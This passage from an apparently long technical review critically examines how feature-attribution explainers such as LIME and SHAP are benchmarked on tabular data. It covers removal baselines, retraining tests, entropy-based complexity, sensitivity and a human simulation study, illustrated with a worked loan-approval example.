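| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

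Explanation A gives the exact fall in score from removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is zero here. But its top two features are neither the pair whose removal lowers the score most nor the pair that best preserves the score when kept alone. Switching on a feature never lowers the model's score, so the disagreement doesn't depend on erratic behaviour by the model.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation must be more than faithful to the model. A list of numbers could be meant to predict small changes, divide up a total or pick out the features that suffice, and somebody has to decide which is meant before a program can test it. This seems right, and it counts against averaging the six measures into one faithfulness score.

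In their credit example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4.

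A comprehensiveness test would not settle which ranking is better. The one-at-a-time ranking scores higher when one feature is removed (4 against 3), but lower when two are removed (4 against 5.5), because its top two features share a single effect. Removing the best pair, one of the interacting features plus missed payments, lowers the log-odds by 7, but neither ranking has that pair as its top two.

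### Regression needs different rules

In classification, the benchmark explains the probability of the predicted class. Removing a feature that supports that class should lower the probability, so the sign of an attribution matters. In regression, an explanation has to rank features by the size of their effect, whether they raise or lower the prediction. For example, a large flaw may lower a diamond's predicted price as much as a good colour raises it.

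Sithakoul and colleagues therefore drop the signs of all attributions in regression, and in four of the measures they also use the absolute change in the prediction. Their plots for Diamonds show that when features are ordered by signed attributions, sufficiency changes quickly at first, levels off, and then changes quickly again because the features with large negative attributions come last. Ordering by absolute values puts all the large effects at the start.

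Taking absolute values is sensible for measures that use only the order of the attributions, but it causes a problem when features are removed in groups. In the second bank's formula, treated as a regression, income contributes 0.3 and debt −0.2. Removing both changes the output by 0.1, but their absolute attributions add up to 0.5. Exact Shapley values can therefore score lower on faithfulness correlation just because two features have opposite effects.

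The effect on infidelity may be worse. The paper doesn't list infidelity among the measures that use the absolute change in the prediction, so if the paper is taken literally, the program compares unsigned attributions with signed changes. In the second bank's formula, the correct slope for debt would then enter as 2 instead of −2, and infidelity would be 0.16, worse than the 0.14 for an explanation of all zeros. If the program works this way, we can learn very little about any explainer from the infidelity results for regression.

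### The choice of baseline

All the removal measures in the benchmark set removed features to zero. Sithakoul and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that zero inputs tend to bring a neural network's output near zero, and they call for more research on alternatives. They also used zero for XGBoost, but their argument doesn't apply there because trees compare features with thresholds instead of multiplying them by weights.

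The meaning of zero also depends on how the data is prepared. The benchmark rescales every input column by rank. Its software can do this with a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution, and the paper doesn't specify which one the benchmark used. Zero is the column's lowest value in the uniform version and its median in the bell-shaped one, so "removing" a diamond's weight could mean replacing it with either the lowest or the median weight in the data.

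In the loan example, the choice of baseline changes which explanation scores higher. Suppose most applicants have an income but no savings, so the median is 1 for income and 0 for savings. Replacing the applicant's income with the median changes nothing, and replacing her savings lowers the model's output by 0.20. The comprehensiveness of an explanation that names income drops from 0.60 to 0, and one that names savings now scores higher. Neither baseline is wrong, since zeros compare her with a person who has nothing and medians compare her with a typical applicant.

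An explainer may have its own baseline, separate from the replacement value in the test. Haug and colleagues varied the explainer's baseline on five tables, replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise, and tracked the loss of accuracy. No baseline was best in every case. Baselines drawn uniformly from each column's range, or taken from the most distant row in the data, often did no better than a random baseline.

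Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, pointed out that this experiment used only one way of replacing features. They varied both settings in 1,350 runs on five tables, with two-layer neural networks. To compare explainer baselines, they measured how far accuracy fell below the level reached by removing features in random order. For local explanations, a larger area means a better ranking:

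| Explainer's baseline | Area below random removal |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours of the case | 0.037 |
| Column medians | 0.081 |
| Sample of the training data | 0.195 |
| Sample of cases from the opposite class | 0.229 |

Changing the baseline made a sixfold difference on the same model. The replacement value used in the test could matter as much. On a synthetic table, replacing features with the most distant values made accuracy collapse within the first 15% of features, to below that of a model trained on shuffled labels. Hameed and colleagues conclude that a steeper fall doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation, since impossible rows can also cause it. They prefer the median to zero for numerical columns and the most common category for categorical ones. They also add up the attributions of one-hot columns that encode the same feature, so that marital status, for example, gets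 one rank and the program always replaces it with a real category.

Newer work has taken up only part of this advice. *XAI-Units* (2025) still uses zero by default because people typically consider it neutral. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) combines the encoded columns, then runs a deletion test on ten tables with the same replacement value for every explainer, the training mean of the original column. A feature can also be replaced with values that fit the rest of the row, but *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that this changes the question, because the answer then reflects relationships in the data as well as the model.

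For a refused loan, an applicant who was only just approved may be a better reference than any average. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose choosing a baseline on the model's decision boundary, though they tested this on synthetic examples. Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from American credit law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The official guidance includes a method that compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo allows such a reference, but its worked example uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. A benchmark that used a just-approved applicant would at least test the contrast that the refused person cares about.

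### First-place counts and random attributions

A first place counts the same whether the winner leads by 0.5 or by 0.002. On Diamonds with XGBoost, Shapley sampling gets a full win with a comprehensiveness of 0.199, against 0.197 for LIME and 0.195 for Kernel SHAP, with standard deviations of about 0.01. All the explainers were run with the same five seeds, so small differences may be more consistent than the standard deviations suggest, but a user would hardly notice them.

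The share of first places also depends on how many explainers are compared. With three explainers on XGBoost, each would get a third of the first places by chance, so the 38% that LIME and Shapley sampling each got on infidelity is only slightly above chance. With six explainers, chance would give each about 17%, and Shapley sampling's 59% on four measures is well above that. The paper also counts first and second places together, which shows that Integrated Gradients and LIME are often close behind.

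The models are a smaller concern. Sithakoul and colleagues didn't tune them, but on Diamonds the network explains 97.9% of the variation in price and XGBoost explains 99.3%. They also dropped ten regression datasets on which the models explained less than 30% of the variation. The results apply to models that predict reasonably well and don't show how explainers perform on poor ones.

To check that the measures respond to anything real, BEExAI generates random attributions within the range of an explainer's output and plots their results for XGBoost on Diamonds beside the curves for Shapley sampling. This check is useful, but the table of scores has no row for random attributions, so a reader can't tell how much of Saliency's 0.302, or of any explainer's infidelity of 0.10, a random explanation would also get.

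Hameed and colleagues included random comparisons in their test. They removed features in random order and also added four columns of random numbers to each table. Once the test reaches features ranked below those columns, further changes in accuracy are not worth interpreting.

On text, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tested how often six measures gave a better score to a relatively faithful explanation than to a random one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best. This supports using them to catch bad explanations, but telling a faithful explanation from a random one is much easier than choosing between two competent explainers. Results from text also may not carry over to tables. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), the source of AUC-TP, sampled Shapley values scored 65.8 on film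 reviews and LIME 59.0, both worse than the 49.3 for random numbers.

Two different explanations can also both score well. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared four explainers on relational databases, which consist of several linked tables. In one case, Kernel SHAP and a method that learns which columns to mask ranked the columns differently, with a similarity of 0.68, but their fidelity scores were very close. If several columns carry similar information, different sets of them can do equally well on a removal test.

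### Removing features and retraining

A model that was never trained on rows of zeros may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) avoids this by replacing the highest-ranked features throughout the data and training a new model. If accuracy falls sharply, the features were informative.

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) ran this test on Adult and on a table of 30,000 credit-card customers, comparing LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and Katakam's own method. Katakam replaced 5% to 50% of the features with their training means and scored each method by the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better.

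| Explainer | Adult | Credit-card default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Katakam's method | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

All five methods are within 0.01 of each other on each table. LIME rises from third on Adult to first on the credit-card data, while Integrated Gradients falls from first to fourth. Shapley sampling had a clear lead in the 2024 benchmark but does not have one here, although the two comparisons also use different models, tables and versions of SHAP.

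This test can't separate the explainers well because removing features barely lowers accuracy. The curve covers removals from 0% to 50%, so dividing the area under it by 0.5 gives the average accuracy. On Adult, this average is between 78.8% and 80.1%, compared with 81.5% before any removal. The loss is probably small because the retrained models can use other columns instead. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) warns that removing a feature may not lower accuracy at all if another feature is correlated with it, even if the original model relied on it heavily.

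Retraining also means that the test measures a different model from the one that refused the applicant, which is the one the bank wants explained. Katakam averages the attributions over all rows before ranking the features, so the result concerns global importance and can't show whether an explanation of one refusal is right.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) finds a further distortion in experiments on images. Features with negative attributions can leave accuracy unexpectedly high after retraining. The paper suggests running the test twice, once removing the highest-ranked features first and once removing the lowest-ranked first. If the explainer is effective, the retrained model should be more accurate when the lowest-ranked features are removed first.

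## The 2026 Porto benchmark: 32 datasets, and how simple the explanations are

Sithakoul and colleagues averaged their BEExAI scores over all the rows they explained, including those the model predicted wrongly. A bank might expect worse explanations for wrong predictions. Pereira and colleagues in Porto tested this in May 2026 by scoring the explanations of right and wrong predictions separately.

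They took 32 classification datasets from TabArena, a regularly updated collection of tables for comparing machine-learning models. On each dataset they tuned and trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model. They picked up to five rows per class that all three models had classified correctly, and up to five that all three had got wrong. They used LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation to explain each model's predictions on these rows. Feature ablation is the one-at-a-time method from the loan example, here with the column mean as the baseline value.

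Pereira and colleagues sorted the models into ten bands by F1 score, from 50–55% up to 95–100%. These are the lowest and highest band averages for the rows that all the models got right:

| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (lower) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
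| Average sensitivity (lower) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |
| Complexity (lower) | 2.43 to 4.43 | 2.57 to 4.69 | 1.48 to 3.10 |

### A faithfulness test that repeats feature ablation

The faithfulness measure favours feature ablation, so its high score is not evidence that it explains models better. The measure, from Quantus, correlates the attributions with how much the model's output drops when each feature is removed, as did the faithfulness test that Bodria and colleagues ran. Feature ablation uses these same drops as its attributions, so it must score 1 if it shares the test's baseline value. It did score 1.00 on some models. The averages are probably lower because the two baselines differed. The explainer used the column mean, while the default in Quantus is "black", a setting made for images.

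Pereira and colleagues noticed the overlap and suggest selectivity as a fairer comparison. It is measured by removing features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracking the model's output. The explainers score similarly on it, with averages that never differ by more than about 0.04 within a band. In the highest band, all three averages drop to around 0.3. The researchers take this to mean that removing features changed the output less there, but their tables treat lower selectivity as better, which would mean that the output fell faster.

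Kernel SHAP's moderate faithfulness is probably due more to sampling than to the definition of Shapley values, since the exact values for the loan applicant score 0.99 on a test of this kind. Pereira and colleagues used 200 samples for each Kernel SHAP explanation, regardless of how many columns the table had.

LIME was erratic, with scores for individual models ranging from −0.54 to 0.98, probably because its kernel was very narrow. Both benchmarks produced their explanations with the software library Captum, whose standard kernel gives a copy at distance D the weight exp(−D²/2σ²). Pereira and colleagues set σ to 0.1, so a copy at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.61 and a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of about four millionths. LIME may therefore have in effect fitted its line to a handful of its 200 copies.

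*s-LIME* (2022) found that at this width LIME gave every feature in a wine dataset a coefficient of zero. *GLIME* (2023) explains that when nearly all the copies have tiny weights, the surrogate's errors on them barely affect the fit, so its penalty on large coefficients shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg had shown that the penalty makes almost no difference at LIME's default settings, which use 5,000 copies and a wider kernel. Pereira and colleagues also suspect the kernel, and limit their conclusion that LIME is unreliable to the settings they tried.

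### Sensitivity, and explanations that stay the same because they are empty

To measure sensitivity, a program adds slight noise to the case x several times and explains each noisy copy x′:

average sensitivity = mean of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

maximum sensitivity = largest ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

E(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the double bars mean the distance between two lists. If three noisy copies shift the explanation by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the average is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.7. The maximum matters to a bank because the average can be acceptable even when an applicant's reasons change completely after her income changes by a few pounds.

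The ranking of LIME and Kernel SHAP reverses on this criterion. LIME is steadier than Kernel SHAP in every band, with an average sensitivity of 0.181 against 1.362 in the 90–95% band. Pereira and colleagues call LIME the most robust of the three explainers, but its average sensitivity is lower than feature ablation's in only half of the bands. LIME does better on worst-case sensitivity, where feature ablation reached a maximum of 72.6 on one model.

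Small gaps in these tables don't mean much. LIME's average sensitivity is higher than its maximum sensitivity in three bands (0.181 against 0.172 in the 90–95% band), which is impossible if both were computed from the same noisy copies.

Low sensitivity isn't always good either, since an explainer that gave every feature zero for every applicant would have a sensitivity of exactly zero. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that widening LIME's kernel makes its explanations more stable and less faithful, so a narrow kernel should make them less stable and more faithful. But the Porto team's LIME had a narrow kernel, and its explanations were stable and unfaithful. Coefficients that had shrunk towards zero would explain this, unless the program rescaled the explanations before comparing them.

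An audit from August 2026, *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, did rescale each explanation's importances to add up to 1. It used 253 records on malnutrition in Madagascar. The maximum robustness score was 1, which meant that noise didn't change the explanation.

| Model | Version of SHAP | SHAP: robustness | LIME: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
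| Random forest | TreeSHAP | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.978 | 0.658 |
| Neural network | Kernel SHAP | 0.694 | 0.738 |

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for tree models without sampling. SHAP was clearly steadier than LIME where the audit used TreeSHAP, and slightly less steady where it used Kernel SHAP. This suggests that sampling noise, rather than the Shapley value itself, caused much of Kernel SHAP's poor sensitivity in Porto, where two of the three models were tree ensembles. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) isolates this noise by changing only the random seed. Kernel SHAP's explanations of the same prediction changed, sometimes substantially, even when the model was confident. Choosing the reference rows by clustering made repeated explanations agree much more closely, but the paper warns that this doesn't make them correct.

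In the audit, TreeSHAP also gave empty explanations for some rows on XGBoost, with a value of zero for every feature. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a tiny constant to each feature's value, which turned these zeros into equal shares for all 83 features. If the explanation of a row's noisy copy is also all zeros, the two match perfectly, so some of the 0.978 may come from empty explanations.

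The audit's other score needs to be read backwards. It defines fidelity as

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x∖T)| / |f(x)|

where x∖T is the case with its top features at their means. The text treats a high score as good, but the formula gives 1 when removing the top features changes nothing. On the neural network, LIME's 0.984 means that removing its top three features moved the score by less than 2%, while SHAP's 0.839 means a change of about 16%. The audit averages robustness and fidelity into a "Trust Score", which favours LIME on the network by 0.812 to 0.729. If fidelity counted the size of the change instead, SHAP would lead by 0.47 to 0.43.

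BEExAI doesn't reproduce LIME's large lead over Kernel SHAP in sensitivity. On the Diamonds network, the maximum sensitivity, multiplied by 100, was 0.076 for LIME, 0.069 for Kernel SHAP and 0.033 for Saliency. Across all neural networks, Saliency came first in 52% of cases and Shapley sampling in 38%. But Sithakoul and colleagues moved each input by up to the same large distance that set the noise in their infidelity test.

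### Complexity as entropy

An attribution is simple, in the sense used by both benchmarks, if a few features have most of the credit. To measure this, ignore the signs and turn the attributions into shares:

p_i = |φ_i| / Σ_j |φ_j|

complexity = −Σ_i p_i · ln p_i

This is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 when one feature has all the credit and reaches its maximum, ln d, when d features have equal shares.

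The loan applicant's Shapley values are 0.50 for income, 0.10 for savings and 0.05 for tenure, so their shares of the total are 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. The three terms are 0.20, 0.29 and 0.20, which sum to a complexity of 0.69. The maximum for three features is ln 3, or about 1.10. The one-at-a-time figures (0.60, 0.20 and 0.05) have a complexity of 0.75.

Raising e to the power of the complexity score gives the number of equally important features that would have the same score. This number is two for the loan applicant's Shapley values. In Porto's highest band, on rows that all the models got wrong, average complexity was 4.97 for LIME, 5.22 for Kernel SHAP and 2.57 for feature ablation. These averages correspond to about 144, 185 and 13 equally important features, so the LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations would be too long for people to read in practice.

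In the loan example, feature ablation is slightly more complex than the Shapley values, but in the benchmark it is the simplest in every band. Noise could explain the difference. Feature ablation gives exactly zero credit to a column if replacing it doesn't change the model's output, while an explainer that relies on sampling gives it a small random number. If the bank's table had 100 more columns that the model ignores, and sampling error gave each of them 0.01, the complexity would rise from 0.69 to 3.73. Income would still have fifty times the credit of any of the added columns, and a chart of the top three features would look the same.

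The widest table in the benchmark has 1,776 features, and LIME had only 200 copies from which to estimate a coefficient for each. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit 200 scores equally well. Pereira and colleagues used ridge regression as the surrogate, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients and so prefers many small ones to a few large ones. Kernel SHAP also had only 200 samples. Random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, one for each of d features, have an expected complexity of roughly ln d − 0.28, which is 7.20 for 1,776 features. The highest complexity scores in the benchmark, which probably come from this table, are 7.16 for LIME and 7.19 for Kernel SHAP. An explanation that really used most of the columns could score as high, so complexity alone cannot distinguish these explanations from noise.

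### Why LIME was simplest in one benchmark and not in the other

In BEExAI, LIME had the lowest complexity on 62% of the neural networks and on every XGBoost model. It also did best on sparseness, which *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measures with the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest (v₁) to largest (v_d), it is

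sparseness = 1 − 2 Σ_k (v_k / Σ_j v_j) · (d − k + 0.5) / d

The score ranges from 0, when all attributions are equal, to 1 − 1/d, when only one is non-zero. This maximum is below the 1 that Sithakoul and colleagues give as the ideal. For three features it is 0.67, and the loan applicant's Shapley values score 0.46.

| Explainer (Diamonds, neural network) | Complexity as reported | Complexity × 9 features | Sparseness |
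|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.081 | 0.73 | 0.790 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.194 | 1.75 | 0.479 |
| DeepLift | 0.194 | 1.75 | 0.482 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.197 | 1.77 | 0.465 |
| Saliency | 0.204 | 1.84 | 0.442 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.205 | 1.85 | 0.436 |

According to BEExAI's *Metrics* page, the program divides the entropy by the number of features, so the third column shows the entropy multiplied by that number to match the scale used in Porto. LIME's explanations were about as concentrated as one that gives equal weight to two features, while the other methods' explanations were closer to one that gives equal weight to six.

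Sithakoul and colleagues put LIME's result down to its sparse linear surrogate. BEExAI's code imports Captum's ready-made LIME class, which fits a lasso unless the user chooses another model. A lasso penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, while ridge regression penalizes their squares, and the loan example shows what a difference this makes. These are LIME's coefficients for the eight possible applicants with equal weights:

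| Surrogate | Income | Savings | Tenure | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Ridge regression shrinks all three coefficients by a third, so their shares don't change. The lasso takes 0.04 off each one. That is a small part of income's coefficient but four-fifths of tenure's, and a penalty of 0.0125 would remove tenure from the explanation. In this example, the choice of surrogate alone lowers LIME's complexity by more than a third.

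The penalty of 0.01 is the default in Captum's source code. Captum's *Lime* documentation page gives 1.0, which would set every coefficient in the loan example to zero. An example on the same page combines ridge regression with random noise, much as the Porto team did, but uses a kernel width of 1.1 instead of 0.1.

So the difference in surrogates probably accounts for most of LIME's change in position. Kernel SHAP had some of the most spread-out explanations in both benchmarks, and only LIME changed position. The comparison doesn't isolate the surrogate's effect, because nobody ran both surrogates on the same tables, and the two versions of LIME also perturb the cases differently.

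Shapley values can be made simpler in the same way as LIME's coefficients. The loan applicant's Shapley values equal the coefficients LIME produces without a penalty, so subtracting 0.04 from each would also lower their complexity to 0.44. But they would then no longer add up to the 0.65 they are supposed to explain.

### Low entropy and human interpretability

Sithakoul and colleagues write that complexity measures quantify "the clarity and human interpretability of explanations". *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, more carefully calls it an assumption that concise explanations are easier to interpret. Cases where the complexity formula gives the wrong answer are easy to find.

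The simplest possible explanation names one feature. "Your savings decided everything" has a complexity of 0, but it is false for the loan applicant. A longer explanation also doesn't always score higher. An explanation that splits the credit equally between income and savings, and gives tenure none, scores ln 2, or 0.69. The Shapley values also score 0.69, although they list three features instead of two.

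For the bank's decision, this two-item explanation is arguably the best because it names the same features as the approval rule. An explanation that named only income would have a better complexity score, but it would leave her thinking she could safely spend her savings.

The score also doesn't depend on what the features are called. Renaming every column with a random code would leave the complexity the same, but no applicant could understand the result. The 100 noisy columns raised the complexity fivefold without changing anything a reader of a top-three chart would see.

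I would call the measure concentration. It can help catch explainers that spread credit over hundreds of columns, as LIME and Kernel SHAP seem to have done here. But we would need an experiment with people to show whether an explanation that scores 0.44 is easier to use than one that scores 0.69. Sithakoul and colleagues recommend combining such scores with human assessment.

### Does the dataset matter more than the model's accuracy?

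Pereira and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends mainly on the complexity of the dataset and only weakly on how well the model predicts. Comparing right and wrong predictions gives some support to the second claim. Averaged over the ten bands, faithfulness was 0.42 on right predictions and 0.40 on wrong ones for Kernel SHAP, 0.88 and 0.87 for feature ablation, and 0.14 and 0.09 for LIME. A bank therefore can't rely on how sensible an explanation looks to tell whether the prediction is right.

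However, the samples are small. A dataset with two classes supplies at most ten rows that the model predicted correctly and ten that it predicted incorrectly, all chosen with a single random seed. If LIME's reported standard deviation of 0.33 describes single rows, an average over ten rows has a standard error of about 0.10, twice the gap between the averages for correct and incorrect predictions. The benchmark could have missed a moderate difference on any one dataset.

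The bands are weaker evidence because a model's F1 score depends heavily on how hard its table is to classify. The models in the 95–100% band were mostly trained on different tables from those in the 50–55% band, so comparing the bands mixes the effect of accuracy with the effect of the data. Separating the two effects would require training good and bad models on the same tables.

The strongest evidence that the dataset affects the scores is a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features, d. But the highest possible complexity is ln d, so wider tables can score higher. Even random attributions would show a correlation, since their expected complexity grows with d in the same way. Dividing each score by ln d would have removed most of this effect. With a fixed 200 samples, the noise in LIME and Kernel SHAP also grows with the number of features. Pereira and colleagues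 describe the relationship with feature count as only weak to moderate for faithfulness and sensitivity, whose formulas don't have this built-in link.

The feature count also seems inconsistent with the complexity scores. The paper mentions only one dataset with more than 150 features, and with 150 features complexity can be at most 5.01. Yet scores above 5.01 appear in five bands, and one dataset, with its three models, can account for only three of them. The features were probably counted before one-hot encoding, in which case the explainers worked with more columns than the paper reports.

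*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026) holds accuracy roughly constant and better supports the idea that the dataset matters. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb trained 85 models on each of two tables and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models on California Housing (8 features) and 27 on Wine Quality (11 features). All of them were tree ensembles. For 50 test rows, they shifted each feature by a fixed amount and calculated the rank correlation between the size of its attribution and the change in the prediction.

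| Table | SHAP | LIME | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.626 | 0.711 | about 0 |
| Wine Quality | 0.290 | 0.313 | about 0 |

Scores varied far more between datasets than between explainers, and more than between models. SHAP's scores for single models ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 on the housing data and from 0.20 to 0.35 on the wine data. The number of features is unlikely to explain this difference, since 8 and 11 are so close. Spieker and colleagues point to the correlated chemical measurements in the wine data, but with only two datasets this remains a guess. LIME may have scored higher than SHAP because the test, like OpenXAI's prediction gap, measures something close to a slope.

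LIME also ranked the same feature first for different models in almost every comparison. The top feature differed between two models in 3% of comparisons on the housing data and fewer than 1% on the wines, against 10% and 12% for SHAP. Either the models relied on the same feature, or LIME's linear approximations hid the differences between them. Where SHAP's top features differed, Spieker and colleagues checked whether each model was more sensitive than the other to the feature SHAP had ranked first for it. This check failed in 76% of cases on the housing data and 66% on the wines, close to what random attributions would produce, so many of the differences probably came from SHAP rather than the models.

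Other kinds of model can differ more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared the order of 435 pairs of features across 20 neural networks and found it unstable for 87% of the pairs. Kernel SHAP's own sampling noise made only 11% unstable with 50 reference rows, and 4% with 200. If the bank retrained its network tonight, two identical applicants, one refused today and the other tomorrow, could get their reasons in different orders.

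## Hase and Bansal: whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers usually use the forward and counterfactual simulation tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim described to test whether people can use an explanation. In the forward task, people predict the model's output for a given case. In the counterfactual task, they say what would have to change in the case to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, make the counterfactual task easier to run on a large scale by editing the case themselves and asking people to predict the model's output for the edited version.

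The loan example shows how this test can catch an explanation that is correct but misleading. A loan officer knows that the bank approves scores of 0.60 or more, that the applicant scored 0.75, and that the Shapley value of her savings is 0.10. If someone asks what would happen without the savings, the officer will probably subtract 0.10, get 0.65 and predict approval. But her score would be 0.55, so the bank would refuse her.

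### What the test has to control for

When people are tested on the same cases that were explained to them, their scores can rise without their learning anything about the model. LIME's explanations include the surrogate's own prediction, so people can give that prediction as their answer. Three earlier experiments had this flaw. Hase and Bansal avoid it by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. In their counterfactual test, people see an explanation of the original case and predict the model's output for an edited version.

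Hase and Bansal also test people before showing them any explanations, and on tabular data their participants were right about 71% of the time. Scores measured after explanations are hard to judge without such a baseline. For example, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that people who had seen its explanations answered 84.1% of forward questions and 75.0% of counterfactual questions correctly.

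Another way to score well is to ignore the model and guess the correct label. Hase and Bansal's model for tabular data is right about 83% of the time, so a participant who always knew the correct label would match its predictions equally often. They therefore chose equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so this strategy scores only 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits change the model's prediction.

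Finally, participants must answer every question. If they could skip cases, a rule that covered 1% of patients could get a perfect score on the few it applied to.

Participants answer the same questions twice, and no control group repeats the test without explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Most of the changes were small, which suggests that practice mattered little.

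### The experiment with 32 students

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and tested ten a second time with new data and a new type of explanation, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. For tabular data, they used the Adult dataset and a neural network. For text, they used excerpts from film reviews and a neural network that classifies each as positive or negative.

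Each student saw one of five types of explanation:

- LIME, with the five most important features, their weights and the surrogate's prediction.
- Anchors, with its if-then rule.
- Decision boundary, a series of small edits that leads from the case to a similar one with the opposite prediction.
- Prototype, which shows the most similar of a set of typical examples and the features that make the case resemble it.
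- Composite, a combination of the other four.

The prototype explanations come from a separate network that classifies cases by their similarity to typical examples, so any difference from the other explanation types may partly reflect a difference between models. This method measures a column's importance by averaging over values that a regression predicts are likely given the rest of the row. This avoids some of the impossible combinations of values that other removal methods create.

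In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back at the ones they had studied. They then studied the same 16 cases again with explanations and repeated the test. In the counterfactual test, they saw each case beside its edited version and predicted the model's output for the edited one, first without an explanation and then with one.

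The results below are percentage-point changes in accuracy, with 95% margins of error. The columns for tabular and text data each combine both tests, and the columns for the two tests each combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Tables | Text | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
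| Decision boundary | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, those from LIME on tables and from the prototype explanations in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal call the improvement from LIME definitive, which is too strong. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance if no explanation helped. A standard correction for 20 comparisons would require p-values below 0.0025, but these two are 0.014 and 0.032. Each combination of data and explanation had only about four tests.

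The experiment also doesn't establish that LIME is better than Anchors on tables, because the difference is 6 points with a margin of error of about 12. LIME's advantage on tables over text is also uncertain, at 10 points with a margin of about 13. Such an advantage is plausible, though, because every row of a table has the same columns. What a student learns about education from one person can help with the next, whereas a word that matters in one film review may not appear in another.

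A rule may not help people answer a counterfactual question because the edit to the input can make the rule stop applying. This happened with a review that began "A bittersweet film", for which the Anchors rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes the prediction positive. The edited version replaced that word with "teary", so the rule gave the students no information about the new prediction. Similarly, the rule "if income and savings, then approve" wouldn't help a loan officer predict the decision for someone without savings. Ribeiro and colleagues consider it a strength of rules that readers can see when a rule applies, but counterfactual questions often concern cases where it doesn't.

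Hase and Bansal suggest that the prototype explanations helped only in the counterfactual test because students could see them beside the case. In the forward test, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, and some said this was difficult.

### Ratings and measured understanding

Hase and Bansal also had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the model "thought what it did", which takes much less work than testing whether it helps them predict the model. On tables, LIME had the highest average rating (5.4), followed by the composite (5.1), which had raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. The prototype explanations had the lowest (4.2), although they were the only type with a significant gain in the counterfactual test.

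Ratings did not reliably predict whether a student's answer was right. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points for tables, and between −2.9 and +5.2 for text. Both ranges include zero, but they also include effects large enough to be useful, which Hase and Bansal acknowledge they have not ruled out.

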